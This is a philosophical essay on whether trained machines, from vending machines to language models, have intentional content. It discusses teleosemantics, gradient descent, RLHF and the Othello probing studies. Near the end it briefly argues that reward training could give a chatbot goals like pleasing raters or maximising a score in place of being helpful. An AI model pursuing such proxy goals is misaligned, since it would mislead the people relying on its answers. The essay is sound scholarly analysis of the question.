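Here it helps that Joan's thoughts have parts. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, she can learn to recognise hearts and kidneys separately at the butcher's. If she has learned a concept for each, she can combine each concept with her idea of an animal having something inside it. The two combinations differ in content because their parts do, even if she never meets an animal to which only one applies. The same goes for sides and angles, which are different features of a triangle. This explanation doesn't work for a frog's signal,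 which has no such parts, or for a person's simplest concepts if the properties they might stand for have always occurred together.

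## Machines as designed things and as trained things, 1985 to 2022

Philosophers developed these theories for creatures that nobody designed. Machines may get functions from more than one source, because they have designers and many of them now also learn. In the 1980s many philosophers treated computers like the fuel gauge, whose needle is about petrol only because of the people who build and read it. But anyone who derives content from functions has to explain why a machine's functions shouldn't count.

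### Dretske's case against machines

Fred Dretske argued in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that computers lack something essential to thinking. He was a thinker even though he couldn't speak Turkish or recognise a nasturtium, and he thought no extra skill would make a computer one.

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, denied that computers even do arithmetic. When someone types "7 + 5" into a calculator, its circuits manipulate electrical pulses to which people have assigned numbers. If we agreed to read the pulses as musical notes instead, the calculator would work the same way. Dretske concluded that symbols are information only if they matter to whatever is manipulating them.

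Dretske's main example in 1985 was a dog that the police had trained to sniff out marijuana. Marijuana puts the dog into an inner state that makes it wag its tail. Dretske allowed that this state means marijuana is present, but denied that the dog believes it, because "it isn't the fact that it means this that explains the tail movement." He thought that when he himself smelled marijuana and wagged his finger, the meaning of his inner state did help to explain the movement.

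To explain how a meaning could cause a finger to move, Dretske argued that relations can be causes, as when a balance tips because one ball is heavier than another. He thought of meaning as a correlation, such as the one between a ringing doorbell and a visitor. Someone who has experienced this correlation responds to the bell differently because of it.

But dogs can experience correlations too. In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989), Beckermann describes a dog called Hasso, who has learned that a bell means there is food in the kitchen. One day his owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. He acts on the meaning he has learned to associate with the bell, whatever the bell means now, and Beckermann thinks the same is true of people.

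Dretske's later theory can accept this, since it says that a state comes to control behaviour because of what the state indicated during learning. But the theory seems to count the dog, and perhaps some machines, as thinkers. In a letter to Daniel Dennett, Dretske accepted that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when first made. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, notes that in 1993 Dretske nevertheless called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because intelligence must come from learning and so can't be artificial. That seems to be a point about the word "artificial", and it doesn't rule out intelligence in a machine that learns.

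### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett once suggested to Jerry Fodor that they begin a discussion of mistakes with a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett thought this reply showed what they really disagreed about, and in 1987 he built an argument on the example.

Dennett's machine accepts US quarters. Quarters and certain metal discs both put it into a state he calls Q. We can't tell from physics alone whether the machine detects quarters or quarters-and-discs. We count it as a mistake when the machine accepts a disc, because its designers and owners want it to accept quarters.

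Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where for some years ordinary vending machines couldn't distinguish the quarter-balboa from a US quarter. The machine works as before, but a US quarter is now the wrong coin. Following Millikan, Dennett holds that the meaning of the machine's first acceptance in Panama depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could recognise quarter-balboas, then it correctly registers the first one it accepts. If it arrived by accident, its state means nothing until someone notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

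Fodor and Dretske could agree with all of this, since they thought a vending machine had only the meanings people gave it. Dennett, however, applied the same rules to people. He imagined that a man called Jones is taken to a planet where schmorses, which look almost exactly like horses, live in place of horses, and that Jones sees one. If it worked equally well to interpret Jones as mistakenly believing that he sees a horse or as correctly believing that he sees a schmorse, Dennett would deny that there was a fact about which of these he believed, as he later did for the frog. His opponents would say that there is such a fact, even if nobody can discover it.

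### The robot and its sleeping owner

To support this, Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule for about 400 years. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule, and if you keep it in one place, somebody might build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can search for energy and move away from danger. You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots or form alliances with them. It might spend a century on a foolish project, or another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

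If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot's plans are about things only because you built it to protect you. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. On that view, we too exist to serve a purpose, though we can ignore it. Dennett concluded that natural selection gives our thoughts their content, just as the robot's makers give its states theirs, and that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

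Robots differ from us in an important way, because their makers had thoughts. When an engineer builds a part to detect low batteries, she already has a thought about low batteries, and the part can get its content from that thought. Natural selection can't give us content in this way. Dennett himself says that the process of selection involves no representation, so it had no thoughts from which ours could get their content.

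This matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, functions that ground original intentionality can't depend on anyone's intentions. A designer's purposes can explain a robot's content without circularity, provided that selection explains the content of the designer's thoughts. But the robot would not then have content in the same way that Joan does.

Dennett's example still makes it hard to believe that all the robot's contents come from its makers. After 300 years, the robot might have a state that helps it avoid a kind of machine that didn't exist when they built it and that they never thought about. Perhaps the state gets its function from the robot's general purpose of protecting the sleeper, as a new bee dance gets its function from the mechanism that produces dances. Or perhaps the robot's own learning gives the state its function, as Dretske thought. Dennett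 replied that if learning can give a state its function within one lifetime, selection can do the same for inborn states over many generations. Most defenders of teleosemantics would accept this.

### Three sources of function in a machine

A coin tester could get a function from its designers, from competition with other designs, or from training. Its designers intend it to accept quarters, which gives it a function before it is ever used. If vending companies keep reordering one model because it accepts fewer discs that aren't quarters, later testers of that model exist because earlier ones worked well, much as useful practices spread by cultural copying. If the tester can learn, it may have its current settings because of how they affected its outputs during training.

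These sources can give different results. Suppose the engineers gave one model a thick case to keep thieves out, but the model sold well because the case kept out damp. In Sober's sense, there was selection for keeping out damp, whatever the engineers intended.

On Shea's account, deliberate design can take the place of a history of stabilisation, so an outcome can be one of a machine's functions because someone designed the machine to produce it. The machine must still produce the outcome robustly. A new coin tester designed to recognise quarters could therefore have that function on its first day if it recognised them whether they were clean or worn. This fits the way engineers talk about their machines, but it relies on the designers' intentions, so it doesn't show that machines could have content without such intentions.

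### How training compares with natural selection

Training is a more promising basis for intentional content than design. A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next, and training changes these weights. In supervised learning, the network receives the correct answer for each input. In reinforcement learning, it receives only a reward, a number that depends on how well it is doing.

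| Process | What varies | What remains | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits in a population | Traits that spread | Their effects on survival and reproduction |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Copies of a program with random changes | The best copies, which supply the next generation | A score that the programmer chooses |
| Reinforcement learning | The actions a system tries | Tendencies to act in ways that led to reward | Total reward over a series of actions |
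| Gradient descent | The weights of one network, from step to step | Weights that produce little error | How a slight change in each weight would affect the error |

The last two can occur together, since many reinforcement learning systems use gradient descent to adjust their weights.

A network with a single weight, w, can illustrate how gradient descent differs from an evolutionary algorithm. The network multiplies its input by w. If the correct output for an input of 2 is 6, w should be 3. The error is the squared difference between the actual output and 6, so if w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16.

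An evolutionary algorithm might replace the network with three copies whose weights are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6. Their errors are about 21.2, 13.0 and 7.8. The algorithm keeps the third copy because its error is the smallest, deletes the other two, and makes new copies of the third with further small changes.

Gradient descent makes no copies. It calculates how quickly the error changes as w changes, which at w = 1 is:

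2 × (2w − 6) × 2 = −16

The minus sign means a larger weight would reduce the error. The program multiplies −16 by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from w, which raises w to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76. The next step raises w to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07. The steps get smaller as w approaches 3.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

Gradient descent looks more like correction than selection. In the evolutionary algorithm, the weight 1.6 outlasted two competing weights. In gradient descent, there were no alternatives to 1.8, and the program replaced it with 2.28. The program also calculated which direction of change would help, whereas mutations are random.

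One reply is that the calculation is only a shortcut for trying rival weights. Weights of 0.9 and 1.1 give errors of 17.64 and 14.44. The error falls by 3.2 as the weight rises by 0.2, a rate of −16, which is the same as the calculation gave. A program that tried both neighbouring weights at every step could therefore follow the same path to 3, and it would be odd if only that program's weight had a function.

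That isn't conclusive, because someone who accepts that Joan has beliefs but her accidental replica has none can't easily insist that identical weights must have the same function.

A better reply is that the network ends up with a weight close to 3 because of what its weights did to its output, just as we have hearts because of what hearts did. Butlin describes training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and changing those that have the wrong ones. He admits that the analogy with natural selection isn't perfect.

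But existing because of its effects can't be enough to give something a function. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Following Shea, he points out that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can build up complicated features over many steps and enable a system to reach an outcome robustly, neither of which the leak does.

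On Garson's idea of differential retention, a thing can get a function by outlasting its rivals, without being copied. This idea fits gradient descent only partly. Garson and Papineau require a population whose members affect one another's prospects. A single weight has no such population, but the weights of a larger network affect one another because they share one error. Suppose a coin tester has two inputs, a reading of 2 from a scale and a reading of 1 from a thickness gauge. Each input has a weight that starts at zero, and the correct output is 5. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the scale's weight to 2 and the gauge's to 1. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, so the error is zero and both weights stop changing. Without the scale, the gauge's weight would have had to grow to 5.

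Connections can compete to remove the error, but here both connections grew and neither eliminated the other. Differential retention seems to describe only those parts of training in which some connections strengthen while others fade. I think gradient descent isn't selection in the ordinary sense but has the feature of selection that teleosemantics needs. It doesn't solve the indeterminacy problem, though, because quarters always have both the right weight and the right thickness, and the tester came to rely on both.

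### Whether training brings the designer back

Someone had to decide that 6 was the correct output. If a network gets content from training only because its trainers know what they want it to recognise, the explanation relies on a mind, as Dretske's early theory relied on a teacher.

Suppose the trainers want a network to recognise cats, but an assistant has carelessly labelled every fox in the training pictures as a cat. Training then reduces the error by making the network call both animals "cat", so it favours that response even though nobody wanted it. The labels affect the weights in the same way whatever anyone intended by them. As with Granny's zinnias, people's intentions are among the causes, but the function needn't consist in those intentions.

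This reply works only if the training itself gives the weights their function. Learned states might instead have derived functions, which come from the mechanism that produced them. Evolution gave animals their learning mechanisms, but programmers design learning algorithms, so on this view a trained network's functions would come from the programmers' purposes. The choice between these views makes little difference for animals, but it affects whether a trained machine has content in its own right.

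### Butlin on machines with goals

Butlin asks which kinds of training make a machine an agent, something that acts in pursuit of goals. One of his examples is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 1,000 categories. Through supervised learning, it learned to produce the label "panda" when a certain inner pattern occurs, because that pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore seems to meet Dretske's conditions for agency. Butlin thinks this shows that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but isn't trying to achieve anything.

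He contrasts it with a system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, but a move in a game changes the situation the player faces afterwards. A player must therefore learn to make moves that score nothing now but lead to points later. The Atari system used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in proportion to this error:

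R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the system is playing a game in which it can pick up a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or open a door. Opening the door scores nothing but leads to a chest worth 10 points. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system moves each estimate by half the error. The first time it goes through the door, its estimate for opening the door stays at zero, while its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The second time, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. That is more than the coin's 2 points, so the system will now prefer the door.

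If a system opens a door because doing so has led to later reward, Butlin calls its behaviour instrumental. He proposes that something is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to whether they lead to later reward. Supervised learning is not sensitive to this, because it only compares each output with the right answer for that input. Butlin therefore concludes that systems trained only by supervised learning are not agents, and he says the same of language models trained only to predict the next word.

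Butlin accepts a surprising consequence of this. We could record everything the game-player does and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The copy would open the same doors, but Butlin says it would have no goals, because its own training wasn't sensitive to what the doors led to. What the doors led to affected only where the training data came from. One could reply that the source of the data is part of the copy's history too. The copy opens the door because the original did, and the original did so because of the chest. Similarly, a person who learns a recipe from her grandmother may never have tried the versions that failed.

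The account is a useful addition to theories of content, even though Butlin's paper isn't about representation. Papineau's theory begins with desires, and a system that has learned to seek reward has something more like a desire than AlexNet does. But the question we asked about the frog also arises here. The reward in an Atari game is the score, so we can't tell from the training history whether the system's goal is to get points, open the chest or make a certain number go up.

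### Cappelen and Dever's credit scorer

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask how a machine's outputs come to mean anything. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes the number a judgement of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. The diagram doesn't answer her question, because with different training data the same program might have learned to judge people's politics or guess their favourite films.

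Its structure therefore doesn't settle what the number means, any more than the structure of Dennett's vending machine settled which coin it was for. Cappelen and Dever look outside the machine for the meaning, and argue that existing theories that do this are too closely tied to human beings. For the content of "high risk", they adapt Saul Kripke's view that a term's causal history determines what it applies to. They use teleosemantics to explain predication, which is the difference between applying "high risk" to Lucie and merely listing her name next to the phrase. They also consider whether teleosemantics can explain how a machine commits itself to a claim.

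That is a more modest use of functions than Millikan's, and it has the advantage that selection doesn't have to ground content by itself. The example also shows why it matters where a function comes from. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and its error was the difference between its score and the assessor's. Suppose the assessors had always been too harsh on people who moved house often. The bank wants SmartCredit to judge who will repay a loan, but the training rewarded it for repeating the assessors' mistake. A harsh score for a reliable customer who moves often is wrong if SmartCredit's content comes from the bank's purpose, but if the content comes from training, the score may accurately represent what an assessor would have said.

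### Word embeddings

We can ask the same question about word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words inside a program. In one common method, the lists start random, and gradient descent adjusts them until each word's list helps predict which words occur near that word. "Cat" and "fox" get similar lists because both often occur near words like "fur" and "tail".

To apply a theory like Millikan's, we have to identify the consumer of these lists and the conditions it needed to succeed. During training, the consumer was the part of the program that predicted nearby words, and it succeeded when the list for "cat" matched the way people use the word in the training text. So the list seems to represent something about the word, not about cats. Neander's theory appears to give the same result, since the program responded only to words.

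Embeddings also contain patterns that nobody set out to produce. If we take the list for "king", subtract the list for "man" and add the list for "woman", we often get something close to the list for "queen". On Shea's account, this pattern represents the difference between men and women only if the system uses it, and the program never had to do that subtraction during training. The pattern may therefore be a by-product of training that represents nothing, even though it carries information we can use.

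A new use could give the same embeddings new content, as with the vending machine in Panama, and that content could concern patients as well as words. Suppose a hospital builds the embeddings into a program that reads patients' letters and decides who should see a doctor first, then trains the whole program on which patients turned out to be seriously ill. The numbers for "breathless" might then stay as they are partly because they helped to pick out people who needed urgent treatment. If the hospital instead trained the program on how receptionists had sorted earlier letters, the numbers would be there because they helped to predict what receptionists do.

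## The case that training gives language models inner content, from 2023

The hospital's program could come to track illness because part of its training depended on which patients were ill. A chatbot learns from text and from people's opinions of its answers, so it is less obvious how anything inside it could be about illness or cats. The main argument that its inner states have such contents depends on how companies train it.

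A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. The network splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers much like a word embedding. Many layers of units then adjust these vectors to account for earlier tokens, and the last layer gives a probability to every token that might come next. In pre-training, engineers run the network on an enormous amount of text. Suppose the text contains "Joan saw a fox by the fence", and the network gives "fence" a probability of 0.1 after "by the". The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Gradient descent changes the weights to make "fence" more probable there. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be about 0.7.

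Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that nothing in pre-training directly favours representing the world or telling the truth. Fine-tuning partly changes this. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them by standards such as helpfulness and honesty. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the language model further.

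### Getting out of the dictionary

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) applies an older puzzle about computers to language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters only leads to other strings. Harnad used the name "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols connect to anything other than more symbols. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but the same problem seems to arise for a vector that depends only on how words occur with other words.

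Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a version of this worry in 2020. In their example, two people on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable, and a very clever octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering both people. The octopus has never seen a coconut on land or learned what any signal stands for. When it sends the signal for "coconut", most of us feel that any meaning the signal has comes from the person who reads it.

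Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects an inner state for "cat" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Cats |
| Sensorimotor | Inner states for how cats look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What a partner in conversation means by "cat" |
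| Epistemic | Stored information about cats, as in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, such as a cat. The other kinds connect representations to each other, which doesn't explain how any of them came to be about anything. The same objection applies to Harnad's own solution, which was to connect symbols to sensory representations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether a language model's states can have referential grounding. They don't claim that the model understands anything or has a mind. Cells in an animal's visual cortex, for example, can represent an edge without understanding what an edge is.

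### Information and selection

The published version of the argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics. An inner state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Dretske and Neander combined correlation with function in a similar way.

Language models meet the information condition indirectly. People write about cats partly because they have met cats, so patterns in their writing carry information about cats. Word order can also reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model with someone who has never been near enriched uranium. Her thoughts are still about uranium because she learned about it through a chain of people that leads back to someone who handled it. On this view, a language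 model is another link in such a chain.

The comparison shows that indirect information can be enough for some contents, but not that a system could get all its contents this way. Someone who reads about uranium can draw on what she already knows about metals and how heavy things feel. In a 2026 post about the paper on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference. Because the information condition is easy to meet, whether a model has content depends mostly on whether it meets the selection condition.

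Their main argument that models meet this condition concerns fine-tuning. Suppose a pre-trained model tends to name Sydney as the capital of Australia because "Sydney" and "Australia" often occur together. Raters who know the capital rank "Canberra" higher, and further training strengthens whatever inner states lead to that answer. If gradient descent is enough like selection, those states are now there partly because they carried information about which city is the capital. A model that still answers "Sydney" has then made a mistake by a standard that depends on facts about Australia. It is a mistake however often the model makes it, just as most of the beavers' splashes could be false alarms.

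Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this history connects the model with the world only through the raters. The model gets both its evidence and its rewards from people. A trainer's control of the rewards would not be enough for the objection, since a trainer decided when to reward Dretske's police dog and the dog's state still meant marijuana. But the dog could also smell marijuana for itself. If most raters believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen the states that led the model to answer "Sydney". As with the bank's credit scorer, it is then unclear whether training gave those states the function of tracking the truth or the raters' opinions.

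Another difficulty is that fine-tuning changes a network that already has most of its abilities from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states which help to produce true answers *persist* through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. Selection can maintain a trait that arose earlier, as it does with penguins' flippers. But a state might also persist because fine-tuning never affected it. To attribute a function to a particular state on these grounds, we would need some reason to think that fine-tuning would have weakened it if it had not helped to produce true answers. The general argument makes it likely that some states in a chatbot meet this condition, but it doesn't identify them.

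The argument has moved closer to teleosemantics. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière thought it was unclear whether training involved the right kind of selection, and they relied on the view that learning could supply functions without such selection. By 2026 they had made a history of selection one of their two conditions.

They have also widened the argument beyond fine-tuning. In 2023 their other source of functions was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt. A prompt might pair "red" and a few other colour words with their screen colour codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and then ask for the code for "cyan". Whether the answer is right depends on the colour. They counted this as real learning because studies had found that its effects resemble those of gradient descent, although the weights stay the same and the effects end with the conversation. This part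 of the case was weak, since it is hard to see what a prompt retains because of its past effects. Their revised version tentatively adds that pre-training itself may give states content in limited domains, such as board games. The evidence for this suggestion is more detailed than the evidence for anything they say about chatbots.

### A network that learned Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc may change colour many times, a list of moves such as F5, D6, C3 doesn't record which discs are black at any point.

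In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on such lists, without the rules or any mention of a board. It learned to give legal moves high probabilities, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

To find out how, the researchers used probes, which are small programs that learn to guess some fact from a network's activations, the temporary values inside the network while it processes an input. The probes guessed whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that they were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board. Because a probe can learn a good deal by itself, the researchers also tested probes on an untrained copy of the network, where they got about 26% of the squares wrong. Training had evidently put information about the board into the activations.

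That result left open whether the network used the information or merely contained it. The forum summary *Large language models learn to represent the world* describes how the researchers tested this. They stopped the network mid-game and altered its activations until the probes' output matched a slightly different position, such as one with a black disc changed to white. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even though the list of moves was the same as before. If the activations had been a by-product, the predictions should have stayed the same.

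This separates a cause of the network's success from something that merely accompanies it, much as the powder and the gloss did for the beetles. A selection history is also plausible, because activations that tracked the board helped the network predict the next move, and training kept the weights that produced them. So the Othello network has a good claim to meet both conditions, and the evidence points to particular states.

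The experiment shows that a network trained only to predict the next item can form and use a representation of something its input never mentions, but it doesn't show that this can be an ordinary physical object, such as a cat. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the list of moves, even if there was never a physical board. Where Joan's cat is doesn't follow from any amount of text in this way.

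### What later Othello studies changed

The first study's simplest probes, which could only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, while more complicated probes got 1.7% wrong. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that simple probes worked well when used to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

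This makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my discs" and "your discs". The finding confirmed that the network keeps track of the board, but corrected the original description of how it does so. On one turn, *black* and *mine* may apply to exactly the same discs, but on the next turn *mine* applies to the white ones. The original probes were right about black and white more than 98% of the time, yet the simplest account of what the network computes doesn't mention either color. We therefore can't tell from a probe's accuracy which of two closely related properties a state represents.

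Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more general possibility that the contents of language models' states, if they have any, may not match any human concept, because the models' histories are so different from ours. A researcher who looks for *cat* in a network might find something that usually goes with cats and is useful for prediction, but for which we have no word.

Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard consider the evidence from their 2025 Othello study much stronger than that of earlier work. Their language models, again given only lists of moves, learned to associate labels such as "C3" with locations on the board and with the spatial relations between them. The Decoder's article on the study, *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*, connects this result with Harnad's problem.

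The relations between the squares of an Othello board do not determine which square each label stands for. In a mirror image of a labelled board, C3 is still next to C4 and every legal game is still legal, but left and right are swapped. A network that has learned all the relations between squares has therefore learned something that fits the board and its reflection equally well. If "C3" nevertheless stands for a square on one side of the board and not the other, something besides those relations must explain why.

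### Structure that a network uses

The mirror is a mild example of a general problem with structural resemblance. Some resemblances between language models and the world are striking. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study in which researchers used the inner states of several models to predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and more accurate for larger ones. In another study, GPT-3 was given the screen codes for some colours and then produced fairly accurate codes for related colours that were not among the examples. Researchers have also found simple mathematical mappings between the vectors of 12 models trained only on text and those of 14 models trained only on images.

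It is very easy to find some mapping between two sets of things. If a pattern of 50 vectors represented whatever it could be mapped onto, it might represent 50 cities, 50 colours or 50 suitably chosen grains of sand. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore give structure only a supporting role. They think it can help determine what a state represents, provided that causes and history also contribute.

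Shea's theory can give structure a larger role without granting content to every structural match. A correspondence counts only if the system exploits it, as the rat in the maze exploits its inner map. In a language model, a pattern of vectors represents the layout of cities if the pattern matches the layout *and* the match explains how the model succeeds at some task. The grains of sand don't qualify, because their arrangement doesn't explain anything that the model does. This account also relies less on a direct causal link with each city, since content depends mostly on the pattern as a whole.

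This would give a language model contents about the world only if two conditions held, and neither is yet well established. The first is that the model uses the pattern. Predicting a city's coordinates from a model's states shows only that the information is there. A better test would be to move the vector for Oslo close to the vector for Madrid. If the model then described Oslo as near Toledo and gave it a Spanish climate, it would be using something like a map. The Othello researchers carried out a test of this kind on their network. To support the structural account of ordinary contents, someone would have to do the same for cities, colours and many other things.

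Success at the task must also depend on the world. A rat's map helps it get food, while a language model's map helps it produce a sentence. We could describe the model's success as getting the distance to Oslo right or as producing what people usually write about Oslo, and in training the two nearly always go together. A structural theory can't avoid this problem by focusing on the pattern of vectors, because it relies on success to choose between the things that the pattern matches.

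### Why neither images nor a body is required

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a model needs either senses or a body that can succeed or fail at something to have inner content, though the comparison with the rat might suggest that it does. They also deny that either is enough, and they defend this second claim with an imaginary device called a sensorigraph.

Suppose millions of people have an implant that records everything they see, hear and feel, and every movement they make. Engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before. The network would connect the word "cat" with the look of fur and the feeling of being scratched, so it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require. But it would learn only from recordings of other people's contact with cats, much as a language model learns from other people's writing. The recordings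 contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree that doesn't give the network's states the function of carrying that information.

They consider CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training tested only whether a picture and a caption belonged together. Surprisingly, they consider a chatbot that has never processed a picture a better candidate if its fine-tuning rewarded true answers.

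This is hard to reconcile with their tentative view about Othello. Tracking the board helped the Othello network predict moves, and tracking cats in photographs would presumably help CLIP choose captions that mention cats. If prediction can give a state the function of tracking discs, it is not obvious why matching can't give a state the function of tracking cats. They could reasonably reply that a strict game leaves a network few other ways to succeed, whereas CLIP can match many pictures by relying on textures and colours that usually accompany cats. But that reply makes the answer depend on what CLIP has come to rely on, so it doesn't justify ruling CLIP out because of its training task.

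Their treatment of robots is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body makes no difference to what the model's states are for. By contrast, engineers train newer systems called vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, on images, instructions and movements together. Some of these models' inner states persist because they helped choose movements that achieved a physical goal. The history of these states is much more like that of the frog's signal, and it depends less heavily on anyone's opinion of an answer.

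In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues investigate whether images help a network to learn. They compare a model trained on both pictures of the board and lists of moves with models trained on moves alone. Even a large advantage for pictures would be compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because images could help a network to learn without being necessary for content.

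The word "grounding" needs similar care in research on how models work. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* traces what its authors call grounding to the middle layers of a network, where parts called attention heads gather information about the surroundings from the input and use it to help predict words. The authors found the same mechanism in two quite different types of network, though not in an older type. This finding concerns how one part of a network's input affects its predictions about another, so it would not persuade someone who doubts that any part of the input is about the world for the network.

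### From representations to beliefs and desires

Even if all these arguments succeed, they show only that a language model has the kind of content a frog has. Joan's belief that there is a cat by the fence does more than register a cat. Together with her wish to feed it, the belief leads her to take a saucer of milk outside.

Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts. One is whether the models have inner representations of the world, and the other is whether they have stable dispositions to act. On representation, they collect conditions from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

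- The system's inner states carry information about the world.
- Those states help to cause its behaviour.
- It reasons with them in roughly the way that people reason with beliefs.
- The structure of the states mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- The states came to carry information through a process like selection.

They conclude that the evidence for representation is strong. The evidence is varied, but much of it comes from different states in different networks. The Othello activations carry information and affect behaviour, while the best evidence of matching structure concerns colours and directions. This doesn't matter for a theory with only one condition, but anyone who requires both information and selection, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, needs a single state that meets both.

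Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious about action. They consider two traditions of thought about beliefs and desires. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, hold roughly that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Representationalists hold that beliefs and desires are inner representations with particular roles, which combine to produce action. Both views require behaviour that is stable enough to count as pursuing a goal.

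Suppose a language model plays the buyer in a bargaining game and refuses to pay more than £50 for a horse, even when the seller pretends to walk away. Saying that the model wants to keep its money explains a lot if it behaves the same way after someone rewords the instructions or replaces the horse with a boat, but very little if a change of wording makes it pay £80. Goldstein and Levinstein find that the way language models play games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires make possible, but they don't think the evidence is decisive.

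On a selection-based theory, a desire requires the right history as well as stable behaviour. Butlin's condition for having goals is that training must be sensitive to later reward. Pre-training and fine-tuning on examples of good answers don't meet this condition. Reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably does on a small scale, since the reward depends on the whole answer, and training can therefore make an opening sentence more likely because of the better sentences it led to.

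That would give a chatbot goals of a sort, but not necessarily the ones its makers intended. An answer that earned a high reward was usually helpful and usually one that raters liked, and it always got a high score from the second network. We can't tell from the history of rewards whether the chatbot wants to be helpful, to please raters or to get a high score, just as we couldn't tell whether the system playing the Atari game wanted the points, the chest or the rising number.

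A person who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it while asleep. But the states that Goldstein and Levinstein put forward as a language model's representations are activations, which exist only while the model is processing something. Although the weights last, they are the same whatever the conversation is about, and it is hard to point to a part of them that means *Canberra is the capital*. A representationalist could say that the model has the belief because its weights reliably produce the right activations when the subject comes up. That isn't unreasonable, since people's memories may work in a similar way. On this view, though, experiments with probes give only indirect evidence of what a model believes, because probes examine activations.

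The AI systems that look most as if they act on beliefs and desires often combine a language model with other components. Suppose Joan asks an AI agent to book a vet's appointment for her cat. Her typed instruction supplies the goal, a file contains the vet's phone number, and a language model decides what to do next. If the number is out of date, the agent will ring the wrong place, though the model may have worked perfectly. The file has no history of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what has the content in such a case, and suggest that different components might acquire it through different histories. A theory that ties each content to the history of some state must then explain how a goal from one component and a fact from another can combine, as Joan's wish and her belief do when she picks up the saucer.

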